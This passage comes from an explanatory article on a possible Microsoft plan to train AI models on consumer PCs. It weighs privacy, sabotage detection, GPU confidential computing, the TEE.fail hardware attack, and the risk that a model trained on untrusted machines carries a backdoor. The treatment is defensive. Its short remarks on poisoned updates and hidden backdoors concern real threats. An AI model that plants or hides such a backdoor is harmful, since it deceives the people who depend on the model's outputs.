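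Gradient leakage matters less in Microsoft's apparent plan than the direct exposure of training examples to the PCs. The coordinator already has the examples, and so does the PC that calculates the gradient. Leakage would become important only if Microsoft trained on files that stayed on owners' PCs.

In that case, Microsoft could protect owners' privacy with encryption that reveals only the sum of many PCs' updates. But the coordinator couldn't then inspect each update, so Krum and similar rules would no longer work in their ordinary form, and sabotage would be harder to detect.

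### Protected computing on GPUs

Some data-centre GPUs can process secret data without exposing it to whoever runs the server. Nvidia introduced this feature, called confidential computing, with the H100. Each chip contains a secret key from the factory and uses it to sign a report of its identity and software. The customer checks the report before sending any data. The data then travels encrypted between a protected virtual machine on the server's processor and the GPU. The GPU blocks other software from reading its memory.

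Researchers at the company Phala Network reported in 2024 that the feature slowed most chatbot jobs on an H100 by less than 7%. Training that moves more data between the processor and the GPU may slow down more.

Nvidia doesn't offer the feature on its GeForce gaming cards, and ordinary desktop processors lack the protected virtual machines that it relies on.

| | H100 with confidential computing | Typical gaming PC in 2026 |
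| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed proof of the GPU's identity and software | Yes | No |
| Protected virtual machine on the processor | Yes, with a suitable server processor | No |
| GPU memory closed to the machine's administrator | Yes | No |
| Who can open the case | Data-centre staff | The owner and anyone in the home |

Windows 11 PCs have a security chip that can sign a record of the software that loaded when the PC started. Microsoft could use this record to reject PCs with a modified version of Windows, as some games do to make cheating harder. This would stop casual cheats, but the chip doesn't encrypt the graphics card's memory.

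Physical access would remain a problem even if gaming cards gained the missing features. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on protected server processors from Intel and AMD. They placed a home-made device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory and extracted secret keys. The keys also let them fake the proof that a job was running on a protected Nvidia GPU. Gamers can open their PCs at any time, whereas a data centre can keep strangers away from its servers.

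### Jobs that could tolerate these limits

The best candidates are jobs that use an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and data that Microsoft may legally give to strangers. Publicly visible data doesn't always qualify, because it may be under copyright. Generating attempts at maths and coding problems with a small open model fits well because there is little to steal and the coordinator can check the results with little computation.

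Training a small open model from scratch is also possible, but a backdoor would be harder to rule out. Microsoft would have to test the finished model carefully and perhaps do the last part of the training on its own machines, though neither step would guarantee that no backdoor remains. A model that controls payments or screens medical scans would therefore be a poor choice for this kind of training.

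Microsoft's leading models and its customers' confidential data should stay in data centres. A company that trains on its own office laptops would have fewer problems, because it knows the machines and has no credits for anyone to steal. It would still have to trust its employees with whatever it sent to their laptops.
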